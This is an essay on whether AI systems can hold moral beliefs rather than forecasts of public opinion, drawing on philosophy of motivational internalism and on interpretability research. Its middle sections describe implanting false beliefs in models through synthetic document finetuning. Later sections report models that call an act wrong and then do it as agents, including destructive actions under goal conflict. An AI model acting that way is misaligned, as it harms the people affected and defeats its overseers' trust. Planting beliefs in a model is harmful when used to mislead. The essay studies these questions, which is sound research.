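The most direct way to distinguish a belief that an act is wrong from a prediction that people will condemn it is to give the system new evidence about public opinion while keeping the facts of the act the same. Suppose a system has a credence of 0.90 that a sale was wrong and expects 80% of people to condemn it. A reliable new poll then finds that only 30% do. The system's forecast should fall to about 30%, but its credence should fall only to the extent that the poll is evidence about whether the sale was wrong.

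How far the credence should move depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of such a poll if the sale was wrong divided by its probability if it wasn't. Suppose the ratio is 1/2. A credence of 0.90 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, so the new odds are 9 × 1/2, or 4.5 to 1, and the new credence is 4.5/5.5, or about 0.82. For the credence to fall to 0.30, the ratio would have to be 1/21, meaning the poll was 21 times as likely if the sale was permissible as if it was wrong. Most polls on moral questions are much weaker evidence than that.

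The credence should also depend on why people changed their minds. If they forgave the hospital because the clinic treated their relatives, their forgiveness is weak evidence about whether the sale was wrong, and the credence should stay near 0.90. If they changed their minds after a careful public inquiry, it should fall further.

Next, the researcher changes the act so that the patients consented and everybody knows it. Both the credence and the forecast should then fall. In a third version, the patients consented but the newspapers never find out, so the credence should fall while the forecast stays high.

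| Change to the case | Credence that the sale was wrong | Forecast of condemnation |
|---|---|---|
| A new poll shows that far fewer people condemn the sale | Falls from 0.90 to about 0.82 | Falls from 80% to about 30% |
| The patients consented, and everyone knows | Falls sharply | Falls sharply |
| The patients consented, but the public never finds out | Falls sharply | Stays near 80% |

A researcher who compared only the system's answers could still mistake a prediction for a belief, because a good forecaster can work out how a principled person would respond to each change. The test is more informative when applied to the system's internal state. The researcher can record how a candidate state responds to the three changes, then alter that state directly and see which conclusions change.

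In the opening section's example, the system is 95% sure that the sale was wrong and expects 60% of people to say so. It expects 61% to condemn the sale if it was wrong and 41% if it wasn't. If the researcher lowers the system's credence from 95% to 5%, the forecast should fall only to 42%, while the system's views on whether the hospital owes compensation should change almost completely. If the state the researcher altered was the forecast, the predicted number of protesters should change a great deal and the views on compensation much less.

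A weakness of the test is that the researcher has to guess whose opinion the system might be forecasting. A system that predicts what well-informed people would say will ignore an uninformed public, so it will appear to have a belief in all three versions. The researcher would then have to tell it that well-informed people had changed their minds too. But their opinion is better evidence than the public's, so a real belief should also change more in response, which makes the two states harder to tell apart.

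Some recent experiments come close to the first part of the test. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, had eight models answer 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale. They then reminded each model of its answer and gave it an argument for a different one. The models' average answers moved 30% to 50% of the way towards the new position when it was one or two points away, but only 7% to 24% when it was at least four points away. A system that simply agreed with people would have moved by a similar proportion at any distance. But every opposing view came with an argument, so the experiment can't show how much the models responded to the reasons and how much to the disagreement itself.

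In another of their experiments, a model heard from three other agents before giving its final answer. The more capable models tended to resist a majority if one agent agreed with them, but gave way when all three disagreed. They may have been yielding to social pressure, but someone who treated each opinion as evidence would do the same. If each opponent contributes a likelihood ratio of 1/2 and each supporter a ratio of 2, two opponents and one supporter lower a credence of 0.90 to 0.82, while three opponents lower it to 0.53.

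In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026), Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues tried to separate these explanations. They told each of six models that it preferred one fruit for decorating a room and that other participants preferred another, then asked it to vote. Four models followed the others more often when the ballot was public than when it was anonymous. GPT-5.1 didn't, but it did when the prompt said the vote would affect its evaluation. Five of the six also conformed more when the others had seen the room and so knew more about it.

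The design would improve the hospital test, even though choosing between a banana and an apple isn't a moral choice and a vote isn't a belief. Whether anyone will see the system's answer has no bearing on whether the sale was wrong, so a belief about the sale should respond to the poll in the same way in either case. If the poll changes the state more when the answer is public, something other than evidence is contributing to the change.

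### How deep an implanted belief goes

Even a state that responds properly to evidence might be shallow, meaning that the system repeats a claim when asked but otherwise ignores it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, measured this by giving models false beliefs and checking how far the implanted beliefs behaved like real ones. They implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, mostly one at a time, including that cakes usually bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F).

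They compared three methods. Prompting puts the claim in the model's instructions. Mechanistic editing changes specific weights associated with a fact. Synthetic document finetuning trains the model on tens of thousands of generated articles, textbook passages and other documents written as if the claim were true.

The researchers tested generality by giving the models tasks in which the claim mattered only indirectly. A model might have to write code for a smart oven, or estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Models that had learned the claim from prompts or documents generally used it in such tasks, but the edited models mostly didn't.

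The remaining two methods, prompting and training on documents, differed in how well the beliefs held up when challenged. The researchers told the models that they had learned something false and should reason from first principles, asked them to find errors in text that repeated the claim, and had another model argue against them for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim. Models trained on documents usually kept it unless it was absurd, and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model. More time to think made little difference. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to combine the advantages of both methods by training models to treat claims in the prompt as true. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the beliefs still didn't hold up against repeated push-back.

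The internal evidence was more mixed. Ordinary truth probes, trained to tell true statements from false ones, classified most claims implanted by prompts or documents as true. Stricter probes, whose training included other implanted claims, identified most of the false ones and missed only the most plausible, such as invented news from around the end of the model's training data. Slocum and colleagues found that one of the stricter probes relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios. Some implanted claims may therefore be closer to suppositions than to beliefs, although the probe also responded to quirks of the synthetic documents.

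A model can also pass some of these tests and fail others. One model had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law and used the law to solve physics problems, but correctly labeled it false when asked to critique a text that stated it. Functionalists can describe this as a partial belief, since the state has some of a belief's functions but not all of them.

All 24 claims were factual, and the researchers list normative beliefs among the things they didn't study. A moral version would be harder to set up. Thousands of documents that treat selling patient data as wrong would also be examples of people condemning it, so training on them could teach a model to predict that people will condemn it as easily as to believe that it is wrong. To find out which the model had learned, researchers could train a second model on documents that report that most people condemn such sales but take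 no position themselves. If both models then gave the same advice to a hospital considering a secret sale, the first model's training would probably have taught it little beyond public opinion.

Two later papers suggest that the form of training matters. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, compared training on politically liberal or conservative conversations with training on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses. Training on the conversations also changed how models behaved on a separate task that measured gender bias. Training on the documents changed the models' attitudes on questions directly about those subjects, but not their behaviour on later tasks. The researchers conclude that stated preferences carry over to actions more readily than beliefs implanted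 as facts.

That comparison is suggestive, though the two kinds of training covered different subjects. The documents may also have had a weak effect because learning what happens on factory farms gives someone a reason to act only if they also think it is wrong or want it to stop. The model could therefore have learned the facts thoroughly without changing how it acts.

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) found that evaluative but non-moral beliefs affected models' behaviour. Models trained to see themselves as worthless voiced needs of their own less often than models trained to see themselves as worthy, by roughly 7 to 15 percentage points. Several other measures depended on how positive or negative the belief was rather than on its specific content, and one moved in the opposite direction from the prediction. So training can give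 a model an evaluative state that affects its behaviour outside the training examples, but those effects don't always match the particular belief.

### One circuit for immoral, rude and careless acts

Where other experiments implant beliefs, Liga, Yu and Magnini started from the components that already produce moral answers in 14 models and examined what else those components do. Their study is the most careful attempt so far to find out whether such components should be called "moral".

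The models had between 1 and 14 billion parameters. A component might respond to a prompt such as "Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally" because the prompt concerns a moral matter, because it calls for a judgment of someone's conduct, or because it contains the word "morally". To separate these explanations, the researchers wrote pairs of phrases that differed by a few words, such as "comforting" or "mocking" a crying child. Five annotators, who didn't know what results the researchers expected, rated 242 pairs, and 227 passed. Of these, 80 were moral and 107 involved another standard, such as manners ("greeting" or "avoiding" the host at a party) or good reasoning ("verifying" or "trusting" a surprising statistic). The other 40 described good and bad things or situations without judging anyone's conduct.

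The researchers had already identified ten attention heads in each model that mattered for moral answers. An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier words to later ones. To measure a head's effect, they ran the model on the worse phrase in a pair, replaced that head's output with its output from the better phrase, and recorded how much the answer changed. They then calculated the ten heads' share of the total effect of all heads.

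The ten heads had about the same share for moral pairs as for pairs about manners, prudence, taste or reasoning. Pooled over all the models, the ratio between the two shares was 1.00 with the word "morally" in the prompt (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). Removing the heads' output also weakened the models' preference for the better phrase by a fifth to a quarter, for both moral and non-moral pairs. If these heads contribute to a model's moral criticism, such as of mockery, they contribute about equally to its non-moral criticism, such as of someone who forgot to inspect a tent.

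The heads may not be specific to conduct. They accounted for about a fifth more of the effect for judgments of conduct than for descriptions of things, but at least half of that difference came from whether the phrase was about a person. When something good or bad just happened to somebody, the heads mattered about as much as they did for conduct, at least when the prompt did not include the word "morally".

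As the opening section reported, removing these ten heads also reduced the difference the models showed between acceptable and unacceptable acts by more than a third on a separate set of 400 scenarios from ETHICS, an existing benchmark of moral judgments. This supports the use standard because it shows that the models rely on the same heads for cases the researchers hadn't written.

Other components had much less to do with morality than they first seemed to. The team searched for features (patterns that a separate program extracts from a model's activity) that distinguished moral from neutral prompts, and found 91 at one layer of a small model. Their average activation was 0.150 on moral prompts and 0.001 on neutral ones. Ending the neutral prompts with "morally" raised the average on those prompts to 0.096, and ending the moral prompts with "typically" lowered it to 0.007. A researcher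 who made only the first comparison might have mistaken features that detect little more than one word for the model's moral concepts.

The models can, however, distinguish moral standards from other standards. After five examples, every model correctly completed phrases of the form "this is a matter of…" for 81% to 92% of the prompts. The researchers also removed the direction associated with moral words in eight of the smaller models. In seven of these, the preference for the better phrase in a moral pair fell by 2% to 11%, and other preferences fell by less or not at all. The models therefore seem to condemn acts mostly through general mechanisms, with a small contribution from information that the matter is moral.

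Using a shared circuit doesn't count against moral belief. Psychologists disagree about whether people have separate machinery for moral judgment, and nobody would stop crediting people with moral beliefs if it turned out that they don't. But the sharing does affect which state counts as the belief. Activity in the shared circuit means something like "this is the worse option", and it is a candidate for the belief that an act is *morally* wrong only when combined with the information about the standard. A functionalist would also expect the combination to have effects that a judgment of bad manners lacks, such as conclusions about guilt or compensation. The study didn't test for these effects.

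None of this separates belief from prediction, because the better phrase in each pair was also the one people preferred. Liga and colleagues' method could help separate them, though, if the same heads were tested on pairs in which the act stays the same and only the public's reaction differs.

### The limits of truth probes

Most of these experiments depend on reading an internal state correctly, and recent work on truth probes gives reasons for caution. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In the early layers, probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" labeled almost every negated sentence incorrectly, apparently because they were responding to the sentence's form rather than its truth. The problem went away in the middle layers.

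Probes trained on simple facts failed on harder statements, such as those that required the model to count how many of five cities were in Germany. Training on a slightly harder task didn't help. A probe trained on statements about two cities scored only 0.57 on statements about five, where guessing scores 0.5. A probe trained directly on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the model's activity contained the information, but in a different form. Multi-step arithmetic caused similar problems. Even adding the question "Is the following correct?" changed the directions that the probes found, sometimes so much that they were nearly unrelated to the originals.

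A probe calibrated on geography may therefore not work on the hospital case. Deciding whether the sale was wrong means weighing the missing consent and the secrecy against the good that the clinic did, which is probably more like a calculation with several steps than like recalling where Paris is. The probe could return a high-confidence score that has little to do with how the model judges the case.

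The scores are also hard to interpret as degrees of belief. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a score of 0.5 might mean that the model is unsure, or that the probe can't detect what it believes. This matters for the hospital test, which depends on distinguishing a fall from 0.90 to 0.82 from a fall to 0.30, because changes in an uncalibrated score can't be read as changes in credence. Researchers would at least have to check the probe against polls on factual questions, where they can work out how far a credence should move.

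Some of these failures may be due more to weak models than to the probes. Herrmann and Levinstein found earlier that the accuracy of probes trained without negated sentences fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they were tested on such sentences. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, ran similar tests on increasingly capable models. The probes failed to generalize to negated sentences on all six topics for Llama 2 7B, but succeeded on all six for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. Current models are far more capable than either, so their representations of truth may be more consistent still. Greater consistency on facts would be a better reason to try probes on moral claims, but wouldn't guarantee that they work there.

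### How the four sample systems do

The **verdict classifier** fails the functionalist test. It has a state that responds to the facts of the sale, but the state's only effect is to produce a label. The classifier can't conclude that the hospital owes anyone compensation or use its verdict in another task. It does pass one part of the opinion test, because its label stays the same when public opinion changes. But that is evidence of a belief only if the system could have responded to opinion, and the classifier has no way to take in a poll.

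The **text predictor** is harder to judge. It was trained to predict words, but Herrmann and Levinstein argue that this leaves open how it does so. Evolution selected people for reproducing, and they still came to have true beliefs. The predictor might represent whether the sale was wrong because this helps it continue a text, but it is difficult to show that it holds that content as a belief of its own. If the state represents the sale as wrong in a newspaper editorial and as justified throughout the finance director's speech, it tracks the speaker's opinion. If it stays the same in both while the output changes, it is more plausibly a belief about the sale, though it does little except help the system predict words.

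The assistant has the most opportunities to meet the requirements for belief, because it can draw conclusions from the wrongness of the sale, defend them under pressure and apply them when it writes a privacy policy. Existing experiments support separate parts of this, showing that models can hold implanted factual claims in a way that affects other tasks and that they evaluate conduct without being asked. But none of the experiments described here varied public opinion while keeping the act the same and tracked an internal state that represents wrongness. Until one does, the assistant is only a plausible candidate for moral belief.

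On the functionalist test, the **strategic forecaster** has a belief about people rather than a belief that the act is wrong, even though its state is coherent, robust and useful to it. The state falls when polls show less opposition, and it stays high if the patients secretly consented but the public still thinks they didn't. The forecaster uses it to estimate opposition and never to work out what the hospital owes the patients.

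The forecaster could also have a second state that responds to the facts about consent and leads it to conclude that the hospital wronged its patients and owes them compensation. Suppose that this state never makes the forecaster less willing to arrange the sale. The state would have the causes of a moral belief and many of its links to other beliefs, but no influence on what the system chooses. To settle whether it counts as a moral belief, functionalists must first decide whether a moral belief has to motivate action.

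## Must a belief that an act is wrong motivate the believer?

Some philosophers, called motivational internalists, hold that someone who judges an act wrong must, at least under certain conditions, have some motivation not to do it. Externalists hold that a person can judge an act wrong, fully understand that judgment, and not care at all. If internalists are right, a system that calls selling patients' data wrong but would sell it without hesitation may have no moral belief about the sale, however well its internal states respond to the facts. On the externalist view, the system's indifference doesn't count against its having such a belief.

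People usually feel some pull towards what they judge right, and when they change their minds, the pull changes too (*Moral Motivation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006). Internalists and externalists agree on this, but internalists think the connection is part of what it is to make a moral judgment, while externalists think it is a fact about human psychology that could have been otherwise.

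### What internalists and externalists claim

Strong internalism is the view that, necessarily, if a person judges that she morally ought to do something, she has at least some motivation to do it. Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues (2011) call this "simple internalism" in *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism*. On this view, a person who judges an act wrong has some motivation to avoid it, but that motivation can be weak. A hospital clerk who thinks selling records is wrong but sells them for a large bribe is not a counterexample if her judgment made her at least slightly reluctant.

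The claim that believing an act is wrong must motivate the believer concerns a person's judgments about her own conduct. A system that condemns the hospital's sale of data cannot prevent it, so its inaction is not evidence of whether it believes the sale is wrong. The relevant evidence is how the system behaves when it could sell such data itself.

Even so, strong internalism seems too strong. A severely depressed nurse may still think that she ought to report the sale yet feel no inclination to. Many internalists therefore prefer conditional internalism, which holds that the judgment necessarily motivates a person only if she meets some condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith defends the rationality version, on which someone who judges an act right either has some motivation to do it or is practically irrational.

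Conditional internalists have to define their condition independently of the motivation it is supposed to guarantee. If being practically rational just means being moved by one's judgments about what is best, they are only claiming that people who are moved by their judgments are moved by their judgments. The philosopher Adina Roskies has raised this objection to Smith.

Someone can also lose her motivation without being depressed or irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a woman who has worked for the sick and poor for 20 years, decides she has done enough and no longer feels moved to continue, though she still thinks she ought to. Deferred internalists can accept that her judgment is a moral one because they require only that it be suitably connected to moral judgments that do motivate, such as her own earlier ones. Communal versions of the view require only that such judgments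 motivate other people in her community.

Externalists deny that a moral belief necessarily motivates the believer. Most of them think it motivates only in combination with a desire, such as the desire to be a moral person. David Brink, an externalist, points out that if sympathy is a deep feature of human nature, moral motivation can be widespread and predictable without being necessary. An AI system might not have sympathy, so externalists have no general reason to expect its moral beliefs to motivate it.

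The dispute also bears on whether moral judgments are beliefs. According to a theory usually traced to David Hume, no belief can motivate anyone without a desire. If moral judgments necessarily motivate and beliefs alone never do, moral judgments can't be ordinary beliefs. Expressivists accept this conclusion, while cognitivists have to reject a premise or, as Smith tries to do, find a form of internalism that blocks the argument.

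### Brink's amoralist

Brink's argument against internalism starts from the amoralist. An example would be a cheerful, clear-headed data broker, good at her job, who says, "I know it's wrong to sell these records without consent, but that doesn't matter to me." If strong internalism is true, she is as impossible as a married bachelor. But she seems conceivable, so strong internalism seems false. The argument also counts against conditional internalism, since she shows no sign of irrationality or mental disturbance.

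Externalists have a further reason to take seriously the skeptic who asks "Why be moral?", because she appears to understand what morality requires and to want a reason to care about it. Internalists have to explain why her question makes sense if nobody can fully accept a moral requirement and remain indifferent to it.

Milevski's *The challenge of amoralism* sets out three conditions the broker must meet to be a counterexample to strong internalism. She must make a sincere moral judgment, understand moral concepts, and have no motivation at all to act on her judgment. Internalists have challenged each of these.

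### Hare's inverted commas

R. M. Hare, in *The Language of Morals* (1952), offered a way to deny that the amoralist makes a moral judgment of her own. A person can use a moral word as if it were in inverted commas, to refer to what other people call good or wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is an unrepentant criminal who hopes for a shorter sentence and tells the judge in a remorseful tone that he knows what he did was "wrong". On this reading, the broker means that people call selling the records wrong.

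Hare reads the amoralist's judgment as a belief about other people's verdicts. That belief may be true and well supported, but it has the same content as a forecast of what people will say. If every completely unmoved speaker uses moral words in this way, then an AI system that calls the sale wrong and is completely unmoved is only reporting or predicting what people say. If some unmoved speakers mean "wrong" in the ordinary sense, the system's indifference doesn't settle whether it believes the sale is wrong.

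Some amoralists don't fit Hare's reading. Suppose the broker says, "Everyone in my business thinks this is fine, and so does the public. They're mistaken, because the patients never agreed. I'm going to sell the records anyway." She can't be reporting the verdict of the people around her, because she has just contradicted it. Hare could suggest that she is reporting the verdict of some other group, perhaps privacy campaigners. But that suggestion has little support if she reached her view by thinking about consent and would keep it after learning that the campaigners disagreed.

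Externalists also object that Hare's reply is ad hoc. Milevski, himself an internalist, thinks it begs the question. The only reason to put the broker's "wrong" in inverted commas is that she isn't motivated, and that is a reason only if moral judgments have to motivate, which is the point in dispute.

The complaint that Hare's reply is ad hoc has less force when the reply is applied to language models. A model learned the word "wrong" by predicting what people write, which gives us a separate reason to suspect that it uses the word to mean "what people call wrong". But this reason applies just as much to a model that refuses to sell the records as to one that sells them, so we can't infer from a model's indifference that it is only predicting what people will say. The suspicion is instead a reason to run the test from the previous section, in which researchers change public opinion while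 keeping the act the same.

### Smith's blind speaker

Smith replies that the amoralist may not have mastered moral concepts. He compares her to a person blind from birth who applies color words as reliably as anyone because a machine lets her feel through her skin how surfaces reflect light. Some philosophers would say that she has the concept of red, while others would say that having it requires the capacity for certain visual experiences. Both sides can agree that she uses the word reliably, so her reliability can't settle the dispute.

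Smith thinks the same is true of the amoralist. Internalists can accept that the broker sorts acts into right and wrong as accurately as anyone and still deny that she judges anything wrong, because they think mastering the concept includes being suitably motivated. This is a good reply to anyone who infers from the broker's reliable usage that she has moral beliefs. It also explains why a language model's close agreement with human ratings can't settle the dispute. But the reply only defends internalism against an argument and gives no reason to accept it.

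The comparison may also underestimate how much a blind person understands. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) reports a study by Judy Kim and colleagues of 20 people born blind and 19 sighted people. The researchers found that the blind participants had developed a rich understanding of color through language alone. So a speaker who lacks the usual experience can learn more from language than which things have which color. Smith could accept that finding and still ask whether this understanding amounts to full mastery.

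Using the comparison against AI systems raises another problem. The blind speaker lacks a usual way of finding out what color something is, whereas the broker has everything she needs to find out which acts are wrong and lacks only the usual response to finding out. It is therefore less obvious that she is missing part of the concept.

The other problem is that a belief learned from people isn't necessarily a belief about people. A blind person who believes that stop signs are red may have only other people's word for it, but her belief is about the signs. If someone secretly painted them all blue, her belief would be false even if everyone went on calling them red. Likewise, a model that learned about wrongness entirely from human writing could have a belief about the hospital rather than about people.

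### Who has to prove what?

Sigrún Svavarsdóttir, an externalist, argues that internalists carry the burden of proof. Someone who seems to make moral judgments without being moved by them may be insincere, confused or depressed, or she may sincerely believe what she says and not care. Internalists rule out the last possibility in advance, so in Svavarsdóttir's view they owe an argument for doing so.

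On the other side, the philosopher James Lenman suggests that if a person's moral belief doesn't move her at all, it is hard to say what distinguishes her from someone without the belief. Most of the amoralists we can easily imagine are only partly indifferent. The broker might sell records herself but resent it when someone sells hers, or advise her daughter to find more honest work. If she had no such reactions, the claim that she still thinks the sale wrong would begin to look empty.

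Lenman's objection is powerful if moral beliefs only motivate. But they can also affect reasoning, and an indifferent broker could still work out which patients deserve compensation and how much. An internalist could reply that these conclusions motivate the broker no more than the original judgment did, so the broker has only a large, well-organized system of classification. The reply has some force, but someone who can reason this way still seems to differ from someone who can't.

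The intuition behind Lenman's objection is strongest for whole communities. Björklund and colleagues describe a case that several internalists use, in which a community calls acts "right" and "wrong" much as we do, but nobody in it has ever been motivated by these labels. It seems strange to say that these people have moral beliefs. These internalists conclude that a single amoralist makes sense only against a background of people who do care. Externalists reply that they can imagine amoralists without any such background, and some internalists respond that the externalists are tacitly assuming one.

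Danielle Bromwich, in *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism*, thinks internalists have conceded too much by explaining amoralists away or weakening their own view to accommodate amoralists. She argues that the everyday examples of amoralism rely on unstated assumptions that internalists have no reason to accept. If so, describing the broker as someone who sincerely thinks the sale is wrong and doesn't care already assumes that someone can sincerely judge an act wrong and be completely indifferent to it. Each side can therefore accuse the other, with some reason, of begging the question.

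Milevski tries to break this impasse with evidence. Suppose an argument convinces Michael that he ought to stop eating animal products, yet he says he has no motivation at all to stop. Milevski finds this so puzzling that he thinks Michael must either have some motivation or admit that the argument didn't convince him. He adds that externalists can't easily prove otherwise, because acting against a judgment doesn't show a complete absence of motivation and people are poor judges of their own motives. This is a fair point about how hard it is to establish amoralism, but it isn't evidence that the motivation exists.

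### Changes of mind

Smith also argues for internalism from the way a good person's motivation follows her judgment. Suppose a libertarian comes to think it is right to vote for the social democrats. If she is good and strong-willed, she will now want to vote for them. Smith thinks externalists can explain this only by giving her a general desire to do whatever is right, from which all her other moral desires derive. But a man who saves his wife from drowning only because it is right, not because he cares about her, has what Smith calls a moral "fetish".

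In *Smith on Moral Fetishism*, Lillehammer (1997) replies that a general desire to do what is right is often admirable. A woman who has temporarily stopped caring about her husband's feelings may resist an affair because she wants to do the right thing. A father who turns in his murderous son, knowing he faces execution, isn't a better person if he also directly wants to send him to his death. Lillehammer adds that externalists can accept that moral beliefs can produce direct concern for other people. They only deny that failing to develop this concern is always irrational.

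Lillehammer's replies seem convincing, and they matter for AI systems because a developer might deliberately give an assistant the general aim of doing what is right. The assistant would then stop arranging a data sale once it concluded that the sale was wrong, just as the libertarian changed her vote. On Smith's view, an assistant that cared about nothing else would have something wrong with its character, but it could still be making moral judgments. A system that aimed to do what people *call* right would often behave identically. The two systems would act differently if they concluded that people were mistaken about the sale.

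In *The Moral Problem*, Smith held that philosophers with rival analyses of moral concepts must misunderstand the concepts they use. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) no longer thinks he has to accuse them of this, and he allows that ordinary moral thinking may be more diverse than he had imagined. He still counts some necessary connection between moral judgment and motivation among the claims that create the central problem of metaethics.

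### Evidence from people

People's opinions about amoralists vary, as we might expect if ordinary moral thinking is diverse. Shaun Nichols asked people without philosophical training about psychopaths, and most said that a psychopath can understand moral requirements without being motivated to follow them. This counts against internalism as an account of the ordinary concept, though a minority disagreed, and understanding a requirement may differ from accepting it.

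Roskies argued that there are real amoralists, people who make moral judgments without being motivated by them. As evidence, Roskies cited people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain. They can reason about moral cases at a normal level and give normal answers, but they often fail to act accordingly, and they lack the usual change in skin conductance when they see emotionally charged material.

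These patients resemble a language model that answers moral questions well and behaves badly, and the objections to Roskies also apply to such a model. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine suggest that the patients may use moral words only in Hare's inverted-commas sense, or may have some motivation after all. A missing skin response shows at most that a usual sign of emotion is absent. This absence would matter little in a machine, which has no skin, and may matter little in people if motivation doesn't have to be felt.

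### Would a machine that knew killing was wrong refrain from killing?

Some people hope that internalism, the view that moral judgments necessarily motivate, could make highly intelligent machines safe. If there are objective moral facts, a superintelligent system should be good at discovering them. If internalism is also true, a system that discovered that killing people is wrong would have some motivation not to kill them.

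Leonard Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, rejects this argument in defending the orthogonality thesis, the view that a system's intelligence and its final goals are independent. Internalism is a claim about which states to call "moral judgments". If a machine knows all of moral philosophy, says that killing is wrong and still kills without reluctance, a strong internalist has to conclude that it doesn't really judge killing wrong. But refusing to call its state a moral judgment doesn't make the machine any less dangerous.

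A comparison that Björklund and colleagues take from the philosopher Jon Tresan helps explain why. In Tresan's sense of the word, a planet necessarily orbits a star, because we don't count anything as a planet unless it does. If a planet drifts away from its star, we'll stop calling it a planet, but this necessity won't pull it back.

An optimist could reply that some internalists think moral judgments themselves produce motivation, so the necessary connection between the two is more than a matter of labeling. But then the optimist has to show that an intelligent machine would form such judgments, and not merely work out which acts people have in mind when they talk about wrongness and what follows from calling them wrong. Intelligence clearly helps with working these things out, but it isn't clear why it would also require the motivating state.

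Dung also gives a reason to expect a machine to keep bad goals even if it can reflect on them. If its only final goal is for one football team to win, switching its support to the opposing team would make its own team less likely to win, so the switch would be a mistake by the standard of its current goal. Learning that another goal is morally better doesn't change this unless the machine already cares about being moral. Internalists don't claim that any moral motivation it acquired would be strong enough to override its existing goal.

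### When a model does what it has called wrong

Language models have made this question less hypothetical. *Principled Under Pressure* (October 2026) examined what it calls a judgment-action gap, where a model can call an act wrong as an observer and then do it as the agent. Researchers ask a model as an observer whether an act is right, then put it in a matching situation as the agent and record what it does.

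The model was OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and the researchers also used the base version from before its post-training. They ran a pilot of 96 scenarios and a main panel of 320. They then ran a further 120 because too few scenarios had passed their screening to reach a minimum fixed in advance. Because the scenarios that passed are a selected subset, the size of the gap among them doesn't show how often the model acts against its judgment in general. OLMo-3 is also far less capable than the best current models.

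The design improves on that of the whistleblowing study, which only asked models what they would do, because a model that answers consistently may still act inconsistently. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the gap between knowing and doing widens sharply when models work as autonomous agents. In stress tests, some models that did well on benchmarks of moral judgment acted destructively when their goals conflicted or they came under social pressure.

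A gap of this kind could be weakness of will. A model might judge that selling the data is wrong and have some motivation not to do it, but have a stronger tendency to finish its task. Strong internalists can accept this description because they don't claim that moral motivation always determines what the agent does.

Externalists can also explain the choice by saying that the model believes the sale is wrong but that this belief doesn't influence what it chooses. Or the model might have no moral belief. It might have predicted what people would say when it answered as an observer, and so had no view of its own to act on when it made the choice.

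The model might also sincerely judge that it is wrong for the hospital to sell the data but fail to recognize, as people often do, that its own situation is the same kind of case. Since internalists connect motivation to judgments about one's own conduct, a model that never judged its own act wrong would not be a counterexample to their view.

We learn little from how often a model does what it has called wrong unless we also know how often it does similar things that it has called permissible. If it does both equally often, whatever produced its answers seems to have no effect on its actions. If it does the ones it called wrong less often, something related to its answers is holding it back, but that could still be a prediction that people will disapprove.

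### Motivation without feelings

Applying this to AI systems requires an account of motivation that doesn't depend on feelings. People often notice their motives as urges or pangs of guilt, and it's uncertain whether current AI systems feel anything. But Milevski points out that the strength of a human motive differs from how intense it feels. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Alfred Mele, a psychiatrist feels an intense desire for a seductive patient and has a much quieter but stronger desire to behave properly. The quiet desire is stronger because it has more influence on what she is inclined to do.

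Psychologists usually measure motivation by how quickly, forcefully and persistently people act. We could measure a system's motivation by how often it refuses tasks it judges wrong, how much pressure it takes to change its mind and whether it looks for another way to achieve the goal. On this approach, a judgment that an act is wrong motivates a system if it makes the system less likely to do the act, other things being equal.

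To test whether a judgment that an act is wrong motivates an assistant, researchers could alter the judgment directly. Suppose they give the assistant 100 tasks in which selling patients' data would help it succeed, and it sells the data in 70 of them. They then weaken the internal state that represents the sale as wrong, and it sells the data in 90. The state was preventing about 20 sales, so it gave the assistant some motivation not to sell. The assistant usually sold the data anyway, which looks like weakness of will.

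If the assistant sold the data 70 times in both conditions, the state would have no detectable effect. That wouldn't prove complete indifference, because with 100 tasks in each condition, a true difference of up to about 13 percentage points could easily go unnoticed. The pressure to sell might also be strong enough in some tasks to hide a weak motive. But researchers can run thousands of tasks and vary the pressure, which they can't do with a human amoralist. This makes Milevski's concern about the difficulty of proving a total absence of motivation less serious for machines.

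A refusal isn't always evidence of moral motivation either. *Principled Under Pressure* cites work by Reblitz-Richardson suggesting that models form a broad representation of morality in pre-training, while post-training adds a thin control for refusals that uses only a narrow, harm-related part of it. Such a model might refuse to sell medical records because the request resembles ones it learned to refuse. If weakening its representation of wrongness didn't change how often it refused, its moral judgment would be as inert as the broker's, even though it behaved much better.

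Researchers would also need to repeat the test when the system is confident that nobody will find out about the sale. A prediction of public anger can also stop the system from making a sale, but it should lose most of its influence in that case, while a belief that the sale is wrong should keep whatever influence it has.

### The strategic forecaster on each view

The strategic forecaster's predictions motivate it to avoid sales that would cause an outcry. But motivation does not turn a forecast into a moral belief on any version of internalism or externalism.

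The case is harder if the forecaster has an additional state that tracks whether the patients consented and what the hospital owes them, but never makes the forecaster less willing to arrange a sale. Internalists and externalists disagree about whether this state can be a belief that the sale is wrong.

| View | Is the unmoved state a belief that the sale is wrong? |
|---|---|
| Strong internalism | No, because it provides no motivation at all |
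| Conditional internalism (Smith's version) | Only if the forecaster is practically irrational |
| Deferred internalism, based on the individual's own judgments | No, because none of its moral judgments has ever motivated it |
| Deferred internalism, based on the community | Possibly, if it belongs to a community whose moral judgments motivate |
| Externalism | Yes, if it meets the other requirements for belief |

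The answer for Smith's version depends on what practical rationality involves. If it involves only choosing good means to one's ends, the forecaster is rational, because it does this very well, and its indifference shows that it doesn't judge the sale wrong. But Smith thinks rationality also places demands on what an agent ultimately wants. If the forecaster falls short of those demands, it could believe the sale is wrong and be irrational for not caring.

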